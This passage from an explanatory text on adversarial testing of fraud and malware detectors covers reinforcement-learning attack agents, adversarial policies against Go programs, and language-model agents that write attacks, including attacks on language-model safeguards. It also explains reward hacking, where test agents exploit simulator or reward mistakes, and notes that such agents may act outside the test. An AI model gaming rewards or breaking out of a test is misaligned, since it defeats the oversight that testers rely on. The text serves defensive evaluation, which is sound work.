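Because of the difference of 10, the agent learns to prepare a payment before submitting it. But early in training, its payments seldom pass. If 5% of them do, a submission brings an average reward of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5, while a change brings −1. The agent may then learn to keep changing the draft until time runs out, and the tester will record no successful attacks on a detector that might be easy to beat.

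The reward must also match the quantity that the test should estimate. Suppose that on the agent's last attempt, a $450 payment has a 30% chance of passing and a $250 payment has a 50% chance. An agent that gets the same reward for every payment that passes will choose $250. An agent rewarded by the amount stolen will choose $450, because its expected reward is $135 rather than $125. The second agent steals more on average but has a lower attack success rate.

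During training, the agent plays a batch of episodes and compares how each action turned out with what it had predicted for that state. The difference is the action's advantage, written Â. A widely used method, proximal policy optimisation, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

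The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, so one lucky batch cannot change the policy too much. If submitting had a probability of 10% in some state and turned out well, the formula's value stops increasing once the probability exceeds 12%. The agent then plays a new batch with the updated policy.

Finally, the tester freezes the policy and runs it against the target on cards that were not used in training. With the fraudster's 60 cards, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Testing on 1,000 cards, still with only five attempts on each, reduces the margin to about 3 points.

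### REPLICANT, an agent that attacks malware detectors

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind to test detectors of malicious Android apps. The agent sees only whether the detector labels an app malicious or harmless, not a score. It has a fixed list of changes that leave the app's malicious behaviour intact, and the features each change affects are known in advance.

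At each step, the agent chooses whether to submit the app or modify it. If it modifies the app, a second part of the policy picks the change. Masking rules out changes that would add nothing or conflict with earlier ones, and prevents the agent from submitting the same version twice.

The agent receives a reward of 100 for a success and -1 for each change and each rejected submission. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so even a slow success has a positive return. An agent that makes twelve changes, gets three rejections and then succeeds has a return of 85.

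An agent that nearly always fails at first might stop submitting. To prevent this, McFadden and colleagues forced a submission every tenth step during training and gave it a reward of zero whatever the outcome. The agent can then find out what a submission leads to without being penalized for failure. Because forced submissions also bring no reward for success, a more experienced agent does better by choosing to submit earlier.

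Training took 25,000 episodes (50 rounds of 500). If the fraud agent needed as many and practised on real cards at $10 each, the training alone would cost $250,000. Practising on a surrogate avoids this cost, but then the attack has to work on a detector the agent never trained against.

To test whether it does, the researchers trained the surrogate and the agent on half of each year's apps and the target on the other half. If the surrogate and the target had learned from the same apps, they would probably have shared some errors, and the attack would have looked stronger than an outsider could make it. The researchers tested the agent on malware from the year after the target's training data, using only apps that every detector caught before the attack. The agent could submit each app up to twenty times.

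The experiments covered seven types of detector, three ways of turning an app into features, and two training years. The surrogate and the target can each use any combination of these, which gives 7² × 3² × 2² = 1,764 pairings. In 42 of them, the surrogate and the target differ only in which half of the data they were trained on.

| Attack | Success when surrogate and target match | Success over all 1,764 pairings | Average queries over all pairings |
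|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT's policy | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Best earlier Android attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choice with the same allowed changes | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| Finished apps that had beaten the surrogate | 59.4% | 43.3% | 1 |

In the last row, the same agent attacks the surrogate until it succeeds, and the researchers then submit the finished app to the target. An app that has just crossed the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's, and it isn't changed again if the target rejects it, whereas the policy can keep changing an app until the target accepts it. The comparison is uneven because the finished app gets one try and the policy gets up to twenty, but on average the policy was ahead within three queries.

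A mismatch between the detectors made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The policy succeeded 87.4% of the time against a different type of detector with the same features, and 73.0% of the time when the type, features and training year all differed.

These rates depend on the apps and the list of changes. When the researchers counted an app as malware only if four antivirus programs flagged it, instead of two, the success rate over all pairings rose to 94.1%. They also calculated how each change would affect the features instead of building and running every altered app, so the results depend on those calculations being correct.

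### What the random baseline adds

The trained agent succeeded in 78.8% of cases. Random choice, with the same changes and the same number of queries, succeeded in 59.4%, so training added 19.4 percentage points. The random-choice result is worse news for a defender than an attack that requires skill, because an attacker who knows nothing about machine learning could do nearly as well with the same list of changes. It also suggests looking at what the changes have in common before worrying about sophisticated attackers.

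Comparison with random choice also showed that some attacks were weak. Against the RAMDA detector, the best earlier attack succeeded 64.5% of the time when the surrogate matched the target, while random choice succeeded 82.6% of the time. Two other published attacks did about as well as random choice over all pairings. These two attacks normally use the target's scores but had only the surrogate's here, so their results may not reflect how well they work with the access they were designed for.

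REPLICANT evaded another detector, DRMD, 90.2% of the time. Random choice succeeded only 16.8% of the time and none of the earlier Android attacks exceeded 34%, so those results alone would have made DRMD seem robust. A high success rate for random choice shows that a target is unsafe, but the target may still be unsafe if the rate is low. A tester therefore needs success rates for both random choice and the agent, measured with the same changes and the same query budget.

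### Agents that play against the target

Some targets, such as game-playing programs, also act in sequence, and an attacker can change their inputs only by making moves of its own. If the tester freezes the target, the target becomes a fixed part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a policy that beats it. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that any player with a fixed policy can be exploited in a zero-sum game.

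In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained adversarial agents to compete against simulated robots. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The researchers trained a new blocker against a runner whose policy was fixed. The blocker won by dropping to the ground in odd poses that made the runner lose its balance, without learning to block. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did better, so the poses were working as adversarial inputs.

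Go provided a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The adversary won nearly all its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat that KataGo detected too late. Skilled human players learned the strategy and also used it to beat KataGo.

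Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on positions built by hand to show the weakness, alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs withstood known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it. Most of the new adversaries won with variations of the same ring attack.

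Testers could not have predicted these losses from KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents, which is analogous to a fraud detector's accuracy on clean data. The adversary is weak against amateurs, so a tester who judged attackers by their general ability would have rejected it, even though it beat KataGo.

### Attack and defence in turn

Real defenders adapt. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and defender as an Adversarial Markov Game, in which the two take turns, each sees only part of the situation, and harmless users also send queries. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with attackers who see only the classifier's decision.

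The two attacks, BAGS and HSJA, already existed, and both move an image from the attacker's chosen class towards the original picture. BAGS searches at random, while HSJA estimates the direction of the boundary between the classes. The image starts at an average distance of 20 from the original, and an attack succeeds if it reduces that distance to within 3 using at most 5,000 queries. The agent adjusts the attack's settings, such as its step sizes, which is much easier than choosing the 3,072 numbers in an image directly.

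The defender compares each query with earlier ones that seemed suspicious. If the query is too similar to them, the defender returns the classifier's second choice instead of its first. A learning defender adjusts this similarity threshold. In the tests, half of the queries came from harmless users, and the classifier's accuracy on those queries stayed close to its original 91.7%.

| What happened | Success of BAGS | Success of HSJA |
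|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no active defence | 5% | 100% |
| Attack learns, no active defence | 100% | 100% |
| Standard attack, fixed defence | 0% | 7% |
| Attack learns against the fixed defence | 93% | 85% |
| Defence learns against the standard attack | 0% | 0% |
| Attack learns against that defence | 30% | 2% |
| Defence learns against that attack | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show how much default settings can mislead a tester. The success rate of BAGS went from 5% to 100% against the same classifier. In the other rows, the side that learned last usually did well, which is another reason to test defences with adaptive attacks. When both sides learned at once, the most successful attackers reached 5% with BAGS and 23% with HSJA. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the margin of error on 23% is about eight points.

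This defence works only against attackers who send many similar queries, so it does not stop an adversarial input that succeeds the first time. It would also be awkward for a bank, because a fraud detector has only two possible outputs, and returning the second choice would sometimes mean approving a payment that the detector had classified as fraudulent.

*Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for a network intrusion detector, which looks for attacks in the data packets passing through a network. The attacking agent alters malicious packets in ways meant to keep them working. The defending agent chooses among four ways of updating the detector, including training it on a few random new examples or on those it classifies with the least confidence. The agents take turns through 120 batches of data.

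The defender's reward is 10 if accuracy exceeds a set level. Otherwise, if r is the share of the training data that it uses and ΔAcc is the change in accuracy, the reward is

$$-10\,r+50\,\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$$

An update that uses 1% of the data and raises accuracy by two percentage points earns a reward of −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Training the detector on its own confident answers earned the lowest average reward, and the agent used that option less and less. This is unsurprising because a successful attack makes a detector confident in wrong answers.

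The table shows the range across three learning methods for the attacker. The figures for the second dataset are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each class.

| Detector's accuracy | CIC-IDS 2017 | ACI IoT 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, before the attack | 96–98% | 93–98% |
| Original detector, under attack | 64–69% | 68–70% |
| After the defender's turn, before the attack | 92–96% | 80–86% |
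| After the defender's turn, under attack | 76–78% | 66–68% |

On the first dataset, the defender recovered part of the accuracy lost to the attack. On the second, accuracy under attack did not improve, and accuracy before the attack fell by roughly ten points. Rivas and colleagues conclude that a few new examples can greatly improve detection, but their results on the second dataset do not support this for an attacker who responds. Their defender's reward also depends on its accuracy after every update, which a bank that waits weeks for its labels could not calculate in time.

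### Agents that write their own attacks

A tester using reinforcement learning must decide in advance what the agent can do. An agent based on a language model can read the target's code and write an attack program itself. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such agents do this against 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers, 51 from published research and 24 from a course that teaches people to break defences.

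The agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much it may alter each image. It must return altered versions of the images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones. This result is easy to check, whatever method the agent used.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages, as a human attacker might. It gets the defended model to run, makes it possible to calculate gradients through the whole model, tries a single gradient step, and then takes many. Each stage tests the one before. For example, a single gradient step that achieves nothing suggests that the gradient is faulty.

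With the best language model in the first version of the study, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, made the single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Most of its failures came before it attempted an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions which that version lacked, so these failures don't show whether the defences are robust.

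In the version published later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research defences. Success against the course defences was a poor guide to success against the research defences. Two language models broke 75% and 79% of the course defences, but 13% and 30% of the research defences.

These results are more than a year old. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones in tests on language-model safeguards, mostly by combining and tuning known ideas. It argues that every new defence should be tested against such automated attacks. Agents can now do much of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could fully automate, but a 37% success rate on research defences means that human experts still have plenty to do.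 A tester also has to confine an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because it may act outside the test.

### How a test agent can mislead

Exploiting a mistake in the simulator can be the easiest way for an agent to earn reward. Suppose the simulated bank resets its count of refusals at midnight and the real bank does not. The agent may learn to make four attempts, wait until midnight and start again. Its success rate will be high in the simulator and much lower on a full copy of the bank's system. That gap is one sign of a simulator mistake. Other signs are a sudden jump in reward during training and a large share of successes at one odd value, such as midnight. The tester should replay a sample of successful episodes on the full copy before reporting any of them.

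The reward can contain a similar mistake. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that agents commonly find ways to collect reward without doing what the designer meant. McFadden and colleagues also built a version of REPLICANT that can see the detector's score, and its reward for each change is five times the drop in that score. If s_t is the score at step t, and γ is 1, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}5\,(s_t-s_{t+1})=5\,(s_0-s_T)$$

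so only the first and last scores count. Now suppose a tester rewarded every drop but forgot to penalise rises. An agent that moved the score from 0.8 to 0.6, back to 0.8 and down to 0.6 again would earn 2 instead of 1, and it could repeat the cycle for as long as the episode lasted. This shows in the records as a return that climbs while the number of successful attacks does not.

Another agent may find a real gap and then use nothing else. If 950 of its 1,000 successes involve the same merchant, the tester has found one weakness and learned little about others. The tester can spot this repetition by counting successes by merchant, hour and amount, then mask that merchant, train the agent again and see how far the success rate falls. If it falls from 60% to 5%, closing one gap would solve most of the problem, at least against this agent, but if it falls only to 55%, the detector has many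 gaps. Repetition matters even more if the attacks later serve as training data. McFadden and colleagues found that their agent could still evade detectors retrained on examples from a narrow, greedy attacker.

Agents also produce inputs that no real person could make. A fraud agent might pay in shops in Lisbon and Tokyo within the same hour, because nothing in its training requires the thief to be physically present. Masking prevents only the impossible actions that the tester anticipated. To find the others, someone who knows the field should review a sample of successes, and the tester should report the success rate with the impossible ones removed. If investigators reject 300 of 600 successes in a test on 1,000 cards, the rate falls from 60% to 30%. The rate might recover if the agent is trained further with those payments masked, since it may find others that work.

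An agent with too little training makes the target look stronger than it is. Two signs of this are a success rate that was still rising when training stopped and a result that changes greatly when the tester repeats the training from a different random start. McFadden and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times for this reason. An agent that does no better than random choice has probably learned nothing useful.

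Short training may have weakened some of the agents in their comparison with earlier designs. They adapted five learning methods from attacks on Windows malware detectors, and allowed all of them the same changes and the same number of queries. Three of the methods trained for 1,000 episodes, compared with REPLICANT's 25,000. Over all 1,764 pairings, these three succeeded in 56.6% to 59.7% of cases, about the same as random choice. Their rewards and learning methods also differ from REPLICANT's, so short training may not fully explain the results, but the experiment cannot rule it out. An agent also needs more training against a stronger target. When McFadden and colleagues attacked detectors that they had repeatedly hardened, the attacks succeeded less and less often until they increased the amount of training.

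A tester can check for most of these faults by running the agent against a detector with a known gap. For example, the tester could alter a copy of the bank's detector so that it passes every payment of $350 to one particular merchant. If the agent cannot find this gap within its budget, its failure to find gaps in the real detector is only weak evidence that there are none.

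## Measuring which situations have been covered

An agent may find no gap because it never tried the payments where the gap lies. Testers can find such omissions by measuring coverage, which is the share of a given set of situations that the training data or the tests have included. A coverage figure means little unless the tester specifies that set.

### Three figures for one detector

Suppose the bank describes each payment by ten yes-or-no factors. A thief chooses six of them: whether the payment is at night, abroad, online, above $350, for gift cards, and to a merchant the card has never used. The other four depend on which card was stolen: whether it is less than a year old, whether its owner used it in the past week, whether the owner travels often, and whether the owner's address changed recently. The ten factors can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

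| Question | Count (invented) | Denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which settings did the training data contain? | 768 | All 1,024 settings | 75% |
| Which settings did the tests try? | 512 | All 1,024 settings | 50% |
| Which of the settings open to a thief did the tests try? | 16 | The 64 settings possible with one stolen card | 25% |

A thief with one card can't change the card's four factors, so the thief can reach only 2⁶ = 64 settings. A gang with cards of every kind can reach all 1,024. The last denominator, the number of settings the attacker can reach, therefore depends on the threat model, and it is the one that matters for an attack.

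The 75% in the first row may overstate how well the training data cover fraud. A setting with 10,000 honest payments and no frauds counts as covered, although the detector was trained on no examples of fraud there. The bank should also calculate the figure for frauds alone.

### Distance from the training data

Images and other inputs that do not divide neatly into factors need another measure. A simple one is the distance from an input x to the nearest training example:

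$$d(x)=\min_i \lVert x-x_i\rVert$$

The tester sets a limit and counts an input as covered if d(x) is below it. The tester can instead use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, accounting for which features usually rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An input one unit above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. An input one unit above average on one feature and one unit below on the other has a distance of 3.16, because that combination is rare.

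*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes surprise coverage, a family of measures that apply such distances to the values inside a neural network instead of to the input.

Distance from the training data shows where that data is sparse, which helps in planning drift tests, but it is a poor guide to errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data dangerous. An adversarial image may differ from a training image too slightly for a person to see, so a distance measure would count it as covered.

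### Lists of operating conditions

Makers of self-driving vehicles list the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive, known as its operational design domain. For example, five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four kinds of road give 60 combinations. Coverage is the share of those combinations with enough test driving. A bank could make a similar list of payment channels, countries and seasons.

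Such a list suits testing for drift because an operator can estimate how often each condition occurs. But it omits whatever its writers did not think of. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a model trained on city scenes that has no category for dogs, so it cannot give a correct answer when a dog crosses the road. They consider it impossible to validate a complete operational design domain.

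An attack can also happen in conditions that the tests covered well. Ferreira and colleagues mention attacks that paint black lines on a road so that a model mistakes them for lane markings. That road may still count as "dry, daylight, city street", a condition covered by thousands of hours of test driving.

### Combinations of factors

Combinatorial coverage counts combinations of a few factors at a time. Ten yes-or-no factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), which makes 180 settings in total. Six tests can cover all of them. The tests below follow a construction that Dwyer and Stevens (2022) describe in *Covering arrays*, part of the documentation for a mathematics program.

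| Test | Factors set to "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Night, abroad, online, above $350, gift cards, new merchant |
| 3 | Night, abroad, online, new card, recent use, frequent traveller |
| 4 | Night, above $350, gift cards, new card, recent use, new address |
| 5 | Abroad, above $350, new merchant, new card, frequent traveller, new address |
| 6 | Online, gift cards, new merchant, recent use, frequent traveller, new address |

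Each factor is "yes" in three of the five tests numbered 2 to 6, and no two factors have the same three. Any two factors are therefore both "yes" in at least one test, and each is "yes" in at least one test where the other is "no". Both are "no" in test 1.

| Combinations counted | Covered by the six tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 180 of 180 | 100% |
| Threes | 660 of 960 | 69% |
| All ten factors | 6 of 1,024 | 0.6% |

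The remaining 1,018 full settings are untried. Suppose the detector misses fraud only when the payment is made at night, online, for gift cards and on a card with recent use. Tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 each contain three of these conditions, but no test contains all four, so the detector passes every test.

Covering every combination of three factors takes only a few more tests than covering every pair. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows 13 tests that cover all 960 three-way combinations in its example. Such sets are much harder to generate for combinations of more factors, although the article reports that newer algorithms can handle up to six at a time in many applications. An attacker can keep adding conditions beyond six until a payment goes through.

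Researchers at NIST developed these measures to check existing tests as well as to design new ones. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests without combinations in mind, yet the tests covered every combination of settings for 82% of the pairs of variables. Kuhn and colleagues treat untested combinations as a sign of the remaining risk, since nobody knows what the software will do with them.

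They also say that a tester can be confident about the combinations that passed. This is harder to accept for a machine learning model, because "above $350" includes every amount from $351 to $500, and a detector that catches a fraud of $400 may miss an otherwise identical one of $420. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes a similar point about neural networks. It divided a network's possible behaviour into small regions and found adversarial examples throughout the space, while natural examples were very sparse.

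The same counting works for training data. If L is the set of combinations in the labelled training data and U the set in some new data, *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares the two by looking for combinations in U that are missing from L. As a share, this is

$$\frac{|U\setminus L|}{|U|}$$

If last month's payments contained 170 of the pairwise settings and the training data lacked 17 of them, the share is 10%. For an attack test, U should be the set of combinations an attacker can reach, including those no one has used yet.

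There is some evidence that coverage figures are useful on ordinary data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used combinatorial coverage to choose training and test sets of handwritten digits. They found that coverage correlated with test error on natural inputs, contrary to an earlier criticism. This result supports using coverage to plan for drift, but not to measure resistance to attack.

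### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the layer before it and outputs a number of its own. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test. For a set of tests T and a network with neurons N, it is

$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

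Neuron coverage is the share of a model's neurons that the tests have activated, not the share of real-world situations they have covered. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Pei and colleagues found that for most of their systems, a single random input ran all of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several similar models disagree. It used disagreement to detect errors, so it did not need labels. It found thousands of errors, including a road scene where slightly darker lighting made a driving model steer into the guardrail. But because the search targeted disagreement as well as coverage, these results do not show that coverage helped.

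Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewarded activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight image models. They then looked at how coverage related to the share of successful attacks, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the model's answers spread over the possible classes.

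| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenly spread answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In their example network of six neurons, the same input gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

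Training a network to use more of its neurons does not help much either. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) tried this in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*. Under projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 13% for an ordinary network, 28% for one trained for coverage and 71% for one with adversarial training. Adding the coverage term to the attack used in adversarial training lowered that network's accuracy from 71% to 34%.

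*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the many variants researchers have proposed since 2017. Kim and colleagues examined a prominent one that measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. The variant's designers had proposed counting only tests that raise the variance, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Running the +10 and −10 tests first gives a final variance of 100, while running them last gives 62.5. In experiments, the order changed coverage by up to 10.42%.

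Language models have the opposite problem, because ordinary inputs already activate nearly all their neurons. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for several models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary text activated 99.9% of the neurons in one model, BERT, leaving almost no room for coverage to rise. Across all models and measures, adding adversarial text raised coverage only about 0.3% more than adding harmless misspellings and similar noise.

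Ren and colleagues found the measures better at reflecting variety. Coverage rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 cases. Using coverage to guide an attack produced slightly more adversarial inputs (4.56% more according to the paper's abstract, 3.35% according to its introduction). A tester could find as many with a slightly longer search, so neuron coverage seems a poor use of resources in an adversarial test.

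### Rare situations

Operators often weight coverage by how common each situation is. If region r receives a share p_r of live traffic and the tests include n_r inputs from it, frequency-weighted coverage is

$$C=\sum_r p_r\,\mathbf{1}[n_r>0]$$

This suits drift tests. If C is 96%, the untested regions can add at most four percentage points to the average error rate, as long as the traffic shares stay roughly the same. An operator that expects the shares to change can recalculate C with the new ones.

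Now consider a region that receives 0.01% of traffic, which at the invented bank is 100 payments a month. The chance that 10,000 random test payments all miss it is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

If the detector is wrong about every payment in the region, its monthly accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. But an adversary who finds the region can send all their payments there, and the detector will be wrong about every one.

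When there are many rare regions, random testing will almost certainly miss some. Suppose 1,000 such regions make up 10% of traffic, and common situations make up the rest. On average, 10,000 random tests miss 368 of the rare regions, even though frequency-weighted coverage is over 96%. Running ten tests in each rare region takes the same number of tests and misses none of these regions, but ten tests may not find a gap that occupies only part of a region.

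### Agents trained to differ

An adversarial agent looks for weak regions directly, but it may find one and stay there. A group of agents can cover more if they try different things. Rivas and Piplai (2026) rewarded such differences in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Each agent alters malicious network packets to get them past a detector. Besides a reward for success, agent n out of N receives

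$$\cos(C_n,P_n)-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq n}\cos(C_n,C_j)$$

where P_n is the agent's current change to the packet's features and C_n is the total of its changes so far. The cosine is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An agent that keeps to one direction earns 1 if the other agents work at right angles to it, and nothing if they all push the same way.

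Rivas and Piplai tested a detector built from many decision trees on CICIDS-2017, a standard collection of network traffic. Each packet has 1,825 features, and the agents could change each feature by up to 0.25. Four agents attacked the detector one after another, and the defender retrained it after each attack. The table shows the detector's accuracy in per cent.

| Attacker | Before the attack | Under attack | After retraining |
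|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.98 | 88.96 | 98.48 |
| 2 | 96.16 | 34.82 | 92.18 |
| 3 | 99.54 | 7.38 | 88.03 |
| 4 | 94.46 | 4.30 | 92.38 |

Rivas and Piplai conclude that retraining protects mainly against changes the detector has already seen. A plot of the agents' changes also suggests that the agents learned different strategies.

It is less clear whether the differences between the agents caused the damage, because the study reports no run without the diversity reward. In another experiment, a single agent attacked three times, with retraining in between, and accuracy under attack fell to 88.80%, then 31.50%, then 4.76%, almost the same decline as with three different agents. Much of the harm may therefore come from attacking again after each retraining, whether or not the agent is a new one. The agents changed the features directly, and the paper describes no check that the altered packets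 would still work.

A bank could measure the benefit of using diverse agents by counting the settings in which attacks succeed. Suppose four ordinary agents achieve 2,400 successes, all in three of the 64 settings open to the thief. Four diverse agents with the same query budget achieve 1,800 successes in 20 settings. The diverse agents succeed less often but find far more gaps for the bank to repair. The bank should count settings rather than directions of change, because two agents can push a payment in different directions and still exploit the same weakness.

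### When to stop

A stopping rule needs a target that the tester can reach. Kim and colleagues object to coverage measures with no upper limit partly because a tester told only to maximise the figure never knows when to finish. Choosing the rule before testing starts prevents testers from stopping as soon as the results look good.

| Stop when | What remains unproven |
|---|---|
| The tester has tried every input the threat model allows | Safety against series of inputs, against attackers with other means, and after any change to the model |
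| The tests cover every combination of three factors an attacker can reach | Safety against larger combinations, other values within a factor, and factors missing from the list |
| Every listed operating condition has a set number of labelled tests | Safety in unlisted conditions, and against the worst input within a listed one |
| The estimated share of traffic in untested regions is below 1% | Anything about an attacker who prefers those regions |
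| Three new agents in a row find no new setting where an attack succeeds | Safety against a different kind of agent, or one with more training |
| The search has used ten times the likely attacker's query budget | Safety against a richer attacker, or many attackers who share results |

The tester can use the random tests to estimate the share of traffic in untested regions. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of regions hit by exactly one test by the total number of tests. In the example with 1,000 rare regions, about 368 would have exactly one test, so the estimate is 368/10,000, or 3.7%. The tester would have to continue testing until the estimate fell below 1%.

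For the rule about new agents, each agent should start from a different random point, and the tester should mask the gaps that earlier agents found. Otherwise, three agents may return to the same easy gap and end the test early. The agents should also have passed the check with a planted gap.

The budget rule is the easiest to apply, but it is probably also the easiest to misjudge. Ten times one likely fraudster's budget is 3,000 attempts, but the 2,000 fraudsters in the earlier example had a combined budget of 600,000.

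## Reading adversarial results beside production accuracy

When a test ends, the tester has counts of the attacks that succeeded and failed. The bank will want to compare these with figures it already has, such as the detector's clean accuracy, its false alarm rate last December and its recall in production records. These figures are shares of different totals, so the tester first has to state the numerator and denominator of each.

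### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

The definition of robust accuracy assumes the worst input an adversary could submit, but a tester has only the worst input that an attack found. Write x′ᵢ for the version of input xᵢ that the attack submits. Over n labelled inputs, the measured robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x'_i)=y_i]$$

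and the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x'_i)\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

The second formula divides by the number of inputs the model got right before the attack. If the tester attacks all of those inputs, RA = CA × (1 − ASR), where CA is clean accuracy on the full set of inputs used to measure RA.

Measured robust accuracy tends to be too high, because a better attack might find errors that the test missed. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public benchmark for image classifiers partly for this reason. The benchmark uses a fixed group of attacks called AutoAttack, and outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is still the benchmark's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

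Robust accuracy also depends on the changes the attacker may make. AutoAttack's default setting lets every colour value in an image change by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls this unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can spot nearly all the altered images. But that objection applies only to these particular images, and an attacker who knew about the detector would also try to get past it.

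For a fraud detector, the tester should apply both formulas to frauds alone. Honest customers do not try to get their own payments refused, and their 995,000 payments would dominate the result. On frauds, clean accuracy is the same as recall, and robust accuracy is recall under attack.

Suppose an agent practises on a surrogate model, then alters each fraudulent payment and submits it to the bank once. It evades detection on 2,700 of the 4,500 frauds that the detector would otherwise have caught, or 60%. The same test can produce four different percentages.

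| Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 frauds that pass because of the attack | 4,500 frauds caught before it | 60% |
| 2,700 frauds that pass because of the attack | All 5,000 frauds | 54% |
| 3,200 frauds that pass, including 500 missed anyway | All 5,000 frauds | 64% |
| 2,700 frauds that pass because of the attack | All 1,000,000 payments | 0.27% |

The first is the attack success rate, and subtracting the third from 100% gives the recall under attack, 36%. A tester should report both, because the attack success rate alone can favour a poor detector. Suppose a second detector catches only half of all frauds when there is no attack, and the agent evades it on 40% of those it would have caught. Its attack success rate is lower, but it catches only 30% of all frauds under attack.

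Every detector had caught the apps in the REPLICANT experiments before the attack, so those apps were probably easy to recognise. Much other malware evaded detection without an attack. McFadden and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for unaltered malware from 2022. If a detector missed that share, and the agent then got 78.8% of the rest past it, the detector would catch less than 8% of the malware.

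### The fraud detector under attack

Let a be the share of frauds in which the fraudster uses the agent. The detector's recall is then

$$\text{recall}=0.9\,(1-0.6a)$$

The table assumes that the number of frauds stays at 5,000 a month and that nothing changes for honest customers.

| Frauds that use the agent | Frauds caught | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 90% | 98.955% |
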